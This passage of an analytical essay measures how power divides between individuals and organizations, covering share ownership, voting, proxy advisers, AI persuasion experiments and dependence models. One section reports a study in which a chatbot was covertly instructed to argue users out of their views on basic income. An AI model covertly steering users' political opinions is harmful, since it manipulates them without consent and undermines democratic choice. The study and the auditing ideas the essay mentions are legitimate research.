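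The household total includes equity in S corporations, which comes closer to individual control. These companies can have at most 100 shareholders, nearly all of whom must be individuals or their trusts, and many are family businesses whose owners run them. US equity in S corporations is about $12.1 trillion. If households hold all of it, it makes up almost a quarter of their total.

The Fed also has a broader figure for who benefits from equities, which adds the shares households hold through funds and pensions. FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities* put it at $66.6 trillion at the end of 2025, or about 60 percent of all equities. So for roughly a fifth of US equity by value, households receive the gains while an organization holds the shares.

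### Listed companies around the world

Researchers can also start from the companies and look up their owners. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, did this in *Global public markets and corporate ownership*, using ownership records for 46,086 listed companies in 98 markets at the end of 2024. These companies made up 99 percent of the world's stock market value.

Institutional investors, such as fund managers, pension funds and insurers, held 47 percent of the world's listed equity, and corporations held 9 percent. Weighting the published country figures by market value puts the public sector at about 10 percent and "strategic individuals", meaning founders, families and other large personal owners, at about 7 percent. The rest, a little over a quarter, belongs to holders who don't have to disclose their stakes, including ordinary people with brokerage accounts and institutions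 with small positions. Individuals therefore directly hold between about 7 and 34 percent.

State ownership varies widely around the world average. The public sector holds 79 percent of listed equity in Saudi Arabia, 33 percent in China and 31 percent in Norway, but only 3 percent in the United States. These figures include sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. *Owners of the World's Listed Companies* (De La Cruz, Medina and Tang, 2019), an earlier OECD survey of the 10,000 largest listed companies, found that institutional investors held 41 percent of equity and the public sector 14 percent. The samples differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable. A rise in US share prices can also lower the state's share of world equity without governments selling anything.

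The two sources give different figures for the United States. In the OECD data, strategic individuals hold 5 percent of listed equity and undisclosed holders 20 percent, so individuals hold at most 25 percent. The Fed put the household share at 40 percent on the same date. Much of the gap arises because the Fed includes private companies and ETF shares, which the OECD leaves out. The rest probably comes from classification. If a wealth manager looks after a family's portfolio, the OECD can record the manager as an institutional investor, while the Fed's remainder method counts the shares as the family's. The Fed's figure better reflects who benefits from shares, and the OECD's who controls them.

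The OECD also reports that in 44 percent of listed companies, the three largest shareholders together own more than half of the equity. The figure is 17 percent in the United States and 42 percent in China. If votes are proportional to shares, the three largest shareholders in these companies can outvote all the others combined.

### How control separates from ownership

Funds are the most common reason that the controller and the beneficiary differ. A fund's clients receive the gains, but its manager usually votes the shares. According to the OECD's *Institutional investor landscape*, asset managers held 65 percent of US listed equity in 2024. The 20 largest managers looked after 38 percent of the assets of all financial institutions, up from 32 percent in 2015.

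Index funds, which copy a published list of stocks, further weaken the connection between owning capital and controlling it. They managed $26.7 trillion in 2024, about 41 percent of all investment fund assets. Their managers can't sell a stock they dislike while it stays in the index. They also have little financial reason to push for changes, because a better-run company adds only slightly to their fees. So the size of a stake is a poor guide to its holder's influence. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of Exxon Mobil with less than 0.02 percent of the shares, after persuading index funds and pension funds to support it.

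Pyramids have the opposite effect on the statistics. Suppose a family owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of company C. The family can decide what C does, although its claim on C's profits is only about 13 percent. C's share register lists B as the majority owner, so a simple count attributes control to an organization when a few individuals have it. In *Corporate ownership and concentration*, Medina, de la Cruz and Tang identify company groups as a dominant form of ownership in several emerging markets. In the OECD data, corporations hold 49 percent of listed equity in Indonesia, 50 percent in Chile and 73 percent in Peru. Learning how much of that equity leads back to families would require tracing each chain of ownership.

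Founders can get a similar result without a pyramid by giving themselves shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

The AI developer Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows an extreme gap between ownership and control. It creates a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. The founders also have about 240 million ordinary shares each. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, which implies that the founders own about 10 percent of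 the equity while holding at least 50.1 percent of the votes. The Class F share has no economic rights, so the founders could give away nearly all their stock and keep the majority vote.

Both voting indices assign all the power at a shareholders' meeting to a holder with 50.1 percent of the votes. At Anthropic that power is limited because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The Class F share also follows the public's votes if most of the founders can't agree on how to use it. An analyst who looks only at legal form would credit organizations with all the control, since the holders are a company and a trust. If the analyst instead looked for people acting in their own right, the founders would get credit for the shareholder vote, but the trustees probably wouldn't get credit for control of the board, because they act for the trust.

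### Studies of corporate networks and corporate size

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, tried to trace chains of corporate ownership worldwide. They began with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and identified their shareholders, the shareholders' shareholders and so on. They gave each owner control over part of a company's revenue, based on the size of its stake, and passed that control up the chain.

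The network had the shape of a bow tie. A small core of firms in the middle owned stakes in one another, directly or through other firms. The owners of firms in the core were on one side, and the many companies that the core owned were on the other. 737 shareholders controlled 80 percent of the corporations' combined value. A group of 147 companies in the core, which Vitali and colleagues called an economic "super-entity", controlled nearly 40 percent, and about three quarters of these companies were financial firms.

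Critics object that the method treats custodians and fund managers as controllers. A custodian holds shares for clients, who may keep the right to vote them, so counting it as a controller is a mistake. The objection is weaker for fund managers, who usually vote the shares they manage. But they spread their money over many companies, and the OECD notes that institutional investors "seldom own controlling equity stakes". Links between the 147 firms also don't show that the firms act together.

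Mizuno and colleagues used similar data but had the reverse problem, because their method attributed BlackRock's control to its own shareholders. A fund manager's rank in such studies depends heavily on a modelling choice, and better data on shareholdings won't settle which choice is right. Both studies found that control is far more concentrated than a list of millions of shareholders suggests, so that finding is better supported than the rankings.

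In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) collected a century of data on the size of US businesses, mainly from tax statistics that group corporations by size and list each group's assets, sales and income. The largest 1 percent of corporations owned about 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 percent by the 2010s. The share owned by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period.

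The American Economic Association's *A timeline of US big business* (2024) notes that sales and income also became more concentrated. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterward. Kwon and colleagues got similar results with other measurement methods and historical sources, so the trend is unlikely to come from how they defined the top group.

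These figures show how assets are divided among corporations and don't include a share for individuals. They can still show a loss of control that the household accounts don't. Suppose a thousand families each own and run a shop, and the shops merge into one company in which every family has an equal stake. Households still own 100 percent of the equity, but each family used to make all the decisions for one business and now has a thousandth of the votes in another. Concentration statistics would show the merger if they already covered the shops.

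Asset shares are an imperfect measure of power, though. A bank's loan and the factory it paid for both count as corporate assets, which overstates the importance of finance. A large company in a competitive market may also have less freedom to choose its prices and products than a small one without rivals.

### Wealth as a measure of individual power

Much of this evidence can also be read as showing the power of individuals, because most companies have owners, and some of those owners are extremely rich people. Winters and Page (2009), in *Oligarchy in the United States?*, rank people instead of organizations by their material resources. In their view, the important divide is between the very rich and everybody else.

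They take their definition of oligarchy from Aristotle and base it on wealth, so it is compatible with free elections. Oligarchs don't need to hold office, conspire or even spend much time on politics. Great wealth gives them both the means to influence policy and a reason to do it. To estimate the difference in power, Winters and Page built several versions of a Material Power Index, using income and wealth data. The basic calculation is

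$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average wealth in a top group}}{\text{average wealth in the bottom 90 percent}}$$

A value of 1,000 means that a typical member of the top group has a thousand times the resources of a typical member of the bottom 90 percent. Winters and Page concluded that a very small group, perhaps the richest 0.1 percent, may have enough power to dominate policy in some key areas.

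Elon Musk's stake in the rocket company SpaceX shows how large the index can now get. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reports that he held about 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes before the company went public. At the target valuation of $1.75 trillion, the stake was worth about $735 billion. If we assume for illustration that the average household in the bottom 90 percent had $400,000, the index for this stake alone would be about 1.8 million. Scripps News' *Elon Musk on brink of becoming world's first trillionaire* (2026) puts his total fortune at close to $1 trillion when the shares were about to start trading.

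The Fed's accounts put Musk in the household sector along with someone who owns a single share. If he bought every share that other Americans hold directly, the household total would stay at 42 percent. Winters and Page are right that one can infer little about power from such a total without knowing how the holdings are distributed.

Different measures also count the same shareholding differently. For example, a founder might own all of a holding company whose only asset is a 30 percent stake in a listed retailer. The stake is worth $30 billion.

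| Measure | What the analyst counts | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Winters and Page's index | $30 billion of personal wealth | An individual |
| OECD ownership data | A 30 percent stake held by a holding company | An organization |
| Kwon and colleagues' concentration figures | All the retailer's assets | An organization |
| Federal Reserve accounts | A company that holds listed shares, and a household that holds the company | Both |

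If the founder dissolved the holding company and held the shares directly, the OECD entry would move to the "strategic individuals" category, although the same person would control the same votes.

An index of private wealth leaves out capital that belongs to no individual, such as the roughly $4.2 trillion of China's listed equity that its public sector owns. It also leaves out ministries, foundations and unions. Anthropic's Class F share would add nothing to its holders' wealth, because it has no economic rights. Each of the founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Doing so would cut that part of their index score by the same proportion, but they would keep their majority vote.

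A person can own much more or much less capital than they control. A fund manager with an ordinary professional's savings may direct billions, while an heir whose money sits in index funds directs very little. The wealth index works best for founders and families who control the companies they own, and worst for passive investors and the state. It shows inequality among individuals well, but it can't show how individuals compare with organizations because it doesn't measure organizations.

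### If AI systems managed the assets

If a pension fund let an AI system choose its investments and cast its votes, neither the OECD database nor the Fed's table would show the change. Each OECD record includes the holder's name, its percentage of the shares, the type of investor, the country and the ultimate parent, and the fund would still count as an institutional investor. An AI system can't legally own shares, so even if one managed a fortune without supervision, a register would list only the company or trust that held the assets.

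Index funds are a partial precedent. They adjust their portfolios automatically when the index changes, but ownership records list them alongside funds whose managers pick each stock. As a result, nobody could tell from a share register that fixed rules now direct trillions of dollars of investment.

The household share could even rise while fewer people make their own investment decisions. If AI agents made it cheap and easy to run a personal portfolio, people might leave mutual funds and hold stocks directly, but let the agents choose the stocks.

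These measures would reflect some consequences of AI. Winters and Page's index would rise if a few people owned the most profitable AI companies. The asset share of the top 0.1 percent of corporations would rise if automation helped the biggest firms grow faster than the rest. The top 1 percent's share could not rise much, since it is already about 97 percent. A stock market boom or a wave of mergers could have the same effect, so neither increase would necessarily be due to AI.

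Regulators could close part of the gap by requiring funds to report who or what decides on purchases and votes. The reports would have to distinguish between using AI to draft, screen and decide, and give the value of the assets under each use, rather than only state whether a fund uses AI.

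## Votes in companies and in public elections

Votes are the easiest resource to count. Registers list who holds them, officials publish the totals, and a vote has no use except to settle a decision. But people and organizations differ greatly in how often they use their votes, and many shareholders let someone else decide how to vote.

### Votes at company meetings

The shareholders of a listed company elect its directors and vote on matters such as mergers, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Most vote by proxy, sending instructions instead of attending the meeting. Fund managers usually vote on behalf of their funds.

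The index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are called the Big Three because they hold so many shareholder votes in US companies. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated that the three cast about 25 percent of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Extrapolating from past growth, Bebchuk and Hirst projected that this share could reach 40 percent within two decades.

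Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reported that the three owned an average of 20.1 percent of the shares at the 250 largest companies but cast 25.0 percent of the votes, because they vote routinely and some other holders rarely do. If the three voted all their shares, these figures imply that the other shareholders voted about three quarters of theirs.

Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* put their combined stake in the average S&P 500 company at around 20 percent in 2025. If other shareholders still vote at the same rate as in 2019, the three cast about 25 percent of the votes, as they did then. Steady growth toward 40 percent would have given them 29 or 30 percent of the votes by 2025, which would require about 24 percent of the shares. Because the 20 percent figure is rounded, their stake may have grown somewhat, but growth seems to be slower than projected.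 Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* notes that Bebchuk had made the projection conditional on the trends of the past two decades continuing.

Unused votes can matter as much as opposing ones. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, describes a 2025 vote at the bank Goldman Sachs, where $80 million in retention bonuses for the two top executives drew objections. Holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote, and about a third of the votes cast went against the bank. Objectors therefore held about a quarter of all shares, and supporters about half. If every absentee had objected, the result would have been close to a tie.

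The Big Three mostly use their votes to keep boards in place. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* reports, using data from Diligent, that Vanguard voted for 8.6 percent of dissident candidates (those who run for a board seat against the company's own nominees), State Street for 11 percent and BlackRock for 14 percent. When holders of a fifth of the shares nearly always back the incumbents, much of the power of those votes belongs to the boards, which ownership tables don't list.

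Levels of support are also hard to interpret because they depend on which proposals reach the ballot. Management resolutions won average support of 95.6 percent in 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, 2026), but boards choose which resolutions to put forward and can avoid the ones they would lose. Shareholder proposals won 27.9 percent in 2026, the highest level in recent years, while their number fell to a new low (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). The fall in number may have raised the average. If ten proposals get 40 percent each and ten get 10 percent, the average is 25 percent. If five of the unpopular ones never reach the ballot, the average rises to 30 percent, although no shareholder has changed their mind.

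### Proxy advisers and investor choice

A large fund manager has to vote at thousands of meetings a year. Many hire proxy advisers, firms that research each item, recommend how to vote and run much of the system for submitting votes. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

A proxy adviser needs no shares, so a voting index calculated from the share register assigns it zero power, even though it can move a large block of votes if many clients follow its advice. Paul Atkins, chair of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained in December 2026 that a few such firms had outsized influence over companies they don't own. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he told investment managers to rely less on any single source of advice.

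The extent of the advisers' influence is uncertain. If an adviser and its clients often agree, the clients may be following its advice, or the adviser, like Dahl's chameleon senator, may be recommending what they already wanted. Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that it would stop issuing benchmark recommendations, its standard advice for all clients (ThinkAdvisor, *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program*, 2025). Researchers could use that change to check whether clients that had followed the benchmark start to vote differently from one another.

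Fund managers have also begun to give investors a say in some votes. In Vanguard's program, an investor picks a general voting policy, and Vanguard votes that investor's portion of the fund accordingly. Semafor reports that 82,000 of the 10 million eligible Vanguard investors, or 0.8 percent, made a choice in 2024. ThinkAdvisor reports more than 80,000 for the 2025 season. Vanguard planned to add its S&P 500 fund in 2026, which would make many more people eligible.

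BlackRock's program looks much bigger when measured in money. According to BlackRock's *2025 investment stewardship voting spotlight* (2025), clients had chosen to direct the votes on about $784 billion of index fund assets. But these clients include pension funds and other institutions, so much of this may be one organization transferring votes to another. Semafor found that take-up at BlackRock and State Street was similar to Vanguard's.

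On 2 December 2026, the SEC told managers of index funds and other passive strategies that they need not vote. They may abstain, pass the decision to their clients, or use mirror voting, which means splitting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, index managers hold 20, other organizations hold 50 and individuals hold 30. Organizations vote all their shares, but individuals vote only a third of theirs.

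| Who votes | Individuals' share of votes cast | Other organizations' share |
|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder, including all individuals | 30% | 50% |
| As described | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Index managers abstain | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Index managers pass votes to their investors, who use 1 percent of them | 16.9% | 83.1% |

If the index managers abstain, individuals gain about 4 percentage points and the other organizations gain about 21. Mirror voting has the same effect, since it leaves the balance among the remaining voters unchanged. In this example, individuals would gain far more by casting the votes they already have.

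### AI in shareholder voting

In January 2026, JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped both ISS and Glass Lewis in favour of Proxy IQ, an AI platform it built itself. Fortune (2026) described this as the first such move by a major asset manager. The company made the same claim in an internal memo quoted by The Daily Upside, but only about its US votes. Banking Dive reported that the company expected to finish the change in the first quarter of 2026.

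Accounts differ on how much of the voting is left to AI. Fortune wrote that the company would rely solely on the platform, which could suggest that AI casts the votes. Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, relays a more limited description from the memo, in which the AI analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Under that description, managers still decide how to vote, although a manager with hundreds of ballots may accept nearly every recommendation.

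JPMorgan's voting advice used to come from another organization and now comes from inside JPMorgan. Neither ownership records nor counts of votes cast would show this change. But US mutual funds have to disclose how they voted, so researchers could compare JPMorgan's votes before and after the switch with those of managers who didn't switch. Suppose JPMorgan's funds backed management on 90 percent of disputed items before and 95 percent after, while comparable funds went from 88 to 89 percent. The switch would then account for about 4 points of JPMorgan's 5-point increase.

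That comparison would measure the effect of the whole switch, including any new instructions JPMorgan gave its staff at the same time. Fortune notes that days earlier President Trump had ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisers, so JPMorgan may have changed its voting policy as well as its tools. To isolate the AI's effect, the company would have to let managers record a preferred vote on some items before seeing the recommendation.

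### Turnout and the chance of casting a decisive vote

Only people vote in public elections, with rare exceptions such as the City of London, where businesses appoint some of the voters. Individuals therefore cast almost all the votes, however low turnout is. In a company, by contrast, individual shareholders who don't vote leave the decision to organizations.

Turnout still affects how power is spread among individuals. The political scientist Michael McDonald estimates that about 52 percent of eligible Americans voted in the presidential election of 1996, 66 percent in 2020 and 64 percent in 2024. Turnout in midterm elections was about 37 percent in 2014, 50 percent in 2018 and 46 percent in 2022. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that studies elections, found that average turnout worldwide fell from 65.2 percent of the voting-age population in 2008 to 55.5 percent in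 2023.

Even a person who votes has very little chance of changing a national result. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin calculated that chance for the 2008 US presidential election in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012). Because states choose the president through the electoral college, they multiplied two probabilities:

$$P(\text{decisive}) = P(\text{state is needed to win}) \times P(\text{state is tied} \mid \text{state is needed})$$

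"What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?" used forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. The chance was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter, and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most, including New Mexico and Virginia.

In a simplified example, a state has a million voters, and forecasters expect an even split with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance of an exact tie is then about 1 in 75,000. If there is a 0.75 percent chance that the presidency depends on this state, a voter there has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.

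These chances are versions of Dahl's M, and they aren't shares of the decision, which would sum to 1. About 131 million people voted in 2008, so at an average of 1 in 60 million, their chances sum to roughly 2.2. The sum can exceed 1 because when a single vote decides an election, every voter on the winning side is decisive at once.

Local votes give each person a better chance of deciding the result, but only if that result is in doubt. In April 2026, a referendum connected with a data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. If forecasters had expected an even split, give or take 5 points, each voter would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of being decisive. If they had correctly expected 66 percent support, with the same uncertainty, the chance would have been about 1 in 110,000. By this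 measure, each resident has less power when the town agrees more strongly, even though the residents together get what they want.

### The data center ballot measures

Local votes in the US on 3 November 2026 illustrated that paradox. Voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). AI companies need these buildings, but opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Voters sided with the opponents on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

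Most of the votes on data centers weren't close. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that 77 percent of the overall vote went against data center development. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, several passed with more than 70 percent of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Some Ohio towns banned all data centers, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) reported that a group supporting data centers had spent at least $2.54 million on television ads to influence Ohio's elections, though the ads may have helped in other races.

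This is good evidence that individuals can still overrule organized business on a matter it cares about. It also partly addresses Bachrach and Baratz's objection to counting decisions, because residents in many of these towns put the question on the agenda themselves. Mahoney found that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives.

Organizations also contributed to the successful measures. The campaign group Conserve Ohio supported ten of them, and collecting signatures is much easier with an association's help. An analyst using a rule of formal authority would attribute the results entirely to individual voters, but one using a rule of personal causation or capacity would have to decide how much of the credit belongs to the organizers.

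The success rate of 40 victories out of 41 is also misleading. Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* describes the places involved as small and rural. Several of the Illinois measures were advisory. Developers can also take a rejected project to another town, unless so many towns refuse that no suitable sites remain. Trapnell notes that Ohio already has more than 200 operational data centers. A fair list of decisions would include the approvals of those centers as well as the 21 questions that went to voters.

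### Votes when AI shapes opinions

Each person's ballot counts equally, no matter what influenced the voter, so a company that can change what millions of people want can have power over an election without having a vote. This kind of power, which Lukes described, is hard to measure because we would need to know what people would have wanted without it. A randomized experiment can measure the effect of a single conversation, because its control group shows what similar people think when nobody has tried to persuade them.

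Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four such experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text and then rated it again. Their partner was either an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

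The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

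The AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An election result might therefore reflect many false claims without the vote totals showing it.

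Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect lasts long enough to influence an election a few weeks away, but controlling opinion over the long term would require many more conversations.

Those conversations may be hard to arrange. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in their daily lives. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy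 at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added news stories and conversation starters to create more openings. But this explains only part of the gap. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still just 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a long discussion. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

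The experiment tested a restrained instruction on one issue, and a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

A chatbot that shifts votes only slightly can still give its company far more power than a single voter has. Suppose that 40 percent of voters in the earlier example, the evenly divided state with a million voters, use one company's chatbot, and that it moves their votes by 1 percentage point toward the company's favoured candidate. That shifts the total by 0.4 points and raises the candidate's chance of winning the state from 50 to about 55 percent. The company's M is then 0.05, roughly 4,000 times that of a single voter. If the effect were a tenth as large, the company would still have about 400 times a voter's power.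 The true effect could also be zero, since the experiment's margin of error on the 1-point figure runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues say persuasive AI could concentrate power if rich organizations use it more, or if the companies that build it decide which positions it will argue for. They also say cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals. Which of these happens depends on who reaches the public and how often, and vote counts don't measure either.

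Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't persuade covertly without the persuasion appearing in its answers, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for a political shift. They would also need to know how often people raise politics with it. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent.

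## How far companies and states depend on people

Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people leverage beyond their votes and shares. Dependence measures try to quantify this leverage.

### Emerson's principle

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea its standard form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

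$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

A person or group depends more on another the more it wants what the other supplies and the harder it is to get the same thing elsewhere. Dependence is also greater when switching is difficult or expensive. A nurse who could work at another hospital across town depends less on her employer than one who would have to move for another job.

Dependence usually runs both ways. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. Suppose a hospital and its nurses depend on each other equally, at 8 on an invented 10-point scale. Neither has an advantage, but each has a lot of power over the other. If the hospital then automates much of the nurses' work and its dependence falls to 3, the hospital has an advantage of 5, even though the nurses need their jobs as much as before.

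Emerson listed four changes that would restore the balance. The weaker side can want less, find another supplier, make the stronger side value it more, or take away the stronger side's alternatives. A union uses the last method when it organizes all the nurses in a city. AI weakens that method in particular, because a union can't recruit software.

Emerson deliberately offered no standard way to measure dependence, and power as he defined it is visible only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse. The lack of strikes at the hospital is therefore as ambiguous as the lack of vetoes from New Haven's Citizens Action Commission.

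He also doubted that anyone has power in general. One actor may dominate a second and submit to a third, so saying that an actor has power means little without saying over whom. If he was right, a single figure for individuals' share of power is meaningless unless something connects these separate relations.

### Coleman's exchange model

James Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) uses a market to model power. In the model, actors, who can be people or organizations, control some things and have an interest in others, and they trade control they care less about for control they care more about. Janssen (1993), in *Sociology in the Economic Mode*, explains that the mathematics comes from the economic theory of competitive markets, except that the market value of what an actor starts with is called that actor's power.

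Let $c_{ij}$ be the fraction of thing $j$ that actor $i$ controls, and $x_{ij}$ the fraction of its total interest that actor $i$ puts in thing $j$. The actor's power $r_i$ and the thing's value $v_j$ are then

$$r_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, v_j \qquad\qquad v_j = \sum_i x_{ij}\, r_i$$

An actor is powerful if it controls valuable things, and a thing is valuable if powerful actors want it. These definitions are circular, but the equations for power and value can be solved together, and setting total power to 1 determines the solution.

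In the simplest case, people control all the labour, organizations control all the goods, and there are no other actors or resources.

| | Interest in labour | Interest in goods |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Organizations | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Since labour is all that people control, their power $r$ equals the value of labour. That value is 0.2 times people's power plus 0.6 times organizations' power:

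$$r = 0.2\,r + 0.6\,(1 - r)$$

The solution is 3/7, so people have about 43 percent of the power. If AI takes over most of the work and organizations' interest in labour drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the same equation gives 1/9, or about 11 percent. People's share falls because their labour is worth much less, even though they still control all of it and have lost no rights or votes.

The two-actor case has a general solution that shows where the numbers come from. If $a$ is organizations' interest in what people supply and $b$ is people's interest in what organizations supply, people's share is

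$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

This expresses Emerson's principle as a fraction. It also implies that people could recover some power by needing less. If they halved their interest in goods to 0.4, their share of power after automation would be 20 percent instead of 11.

Owning goods would do more to protect people's share. If people controlled a quarter of the goods as well as all the labour, their share would start at 54 percent and fall to 35 percent. But in the model, a resource counts toward the share of whoever controls it, so savers whose fund manager makes all the decisions would not get this protection.

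### The assumptions behind the 43 percent

The model's most important assumption is free exchange. Anyone can trade control over one thing for control over any other at the going rate, which is why the model can treat power as general despite Emerson's doubt about doing so. Real societies block many of these trades. A worker can't legally sell a vote to make up for a lost wage, and a company can't legally buy a verdict. A state that conscripts soldiers takes their labour without paying what it is worth, so a model of voluntary trade misses much of the state's power.

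Some political exchange does occur, since parties offer policies in return for votes. If organizations put 0.2 of their interest in people's votes and 0.1 in their labour, people's share after automation would be 27 percent. Whether this figure is better depends on how freely people can turn votes into the things they want. That they can do so freely is an assumption of the model.

The model also assumes perfect competition. Janssen objects that this assumption suits a world where every actor is small and takes the exchange rates as given, but doesn't explain where the rates come from. He would have preferred game theory, which specifies what each player can do and how those actions affect the others. The objection is serious here because large employers and unions use their size to change the rates.

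Janssen also criticises Coleman's use of Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which an actor spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each thing, whatever the prices. A change in one market therefore has no effect on spending in another. But when companies replace workers with AI, they spend less on labour because AI has become cheaper. The model can't predict the fall from 0.6 to 0.1, so an analyst has to enter it by hand, and the model then calculates the effect on power.

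Coleman's model also has trouble with collective decisions. If ten companies would all gain from a tax cut, each may wait for the others to pay for the lobbying. *The Market Value of Weighted Votes* (Feld, Grofman and Ray, 2002) recounts that Coleman tried to avoid this free-rider problem by limiting the model to decisions where each actor controls a share of the probability of the outcome, then admitted that no real case of interest comes close to this. He instead used a voting index that was essentially Banzhaf's.

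Feld and his co-authors propose measuring voting power by the price of votes. Take a committee where one member has three votes and four members have one each. The Banzhaf index gives the large member 64 percent of the power, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives 60 percent. But someone buying a majority could replace the large member's three votes with those of any three other members. The two sets of votes should therefore cost the same, which gives the large member three-sevenths of the power, or 43 percent. This applies Emerson's point that people have less power over those who have alternatives to them.

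Researchers have applied Coleman's approach to real politics, though not to the division of power between individuals and organizations. König (1992), in *Kollektive Entscheidungsfindung im Politikfeld 'Arbeit'*, extended it to West German labour law in the 1980s. The study identified 127 ministries, parties, unions, employers' associations and other bodies, and interviewed representatives of 126, typically department heads or directors, about their organizations' interests and whom they exchanged information with. Individuals acting in their own right weren't included as actors, so the study's design set their share of power at zero.

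When employers opposed exempting women or severely disabled workers from new rules on temporary and part-time work, associations representing disadvantaged groups threatened to mobilize their members. König counts this as bargaining between organizations, but the members still mattered to the outcome because the threat depended on their willingness to turn out.

### Labour's share of income

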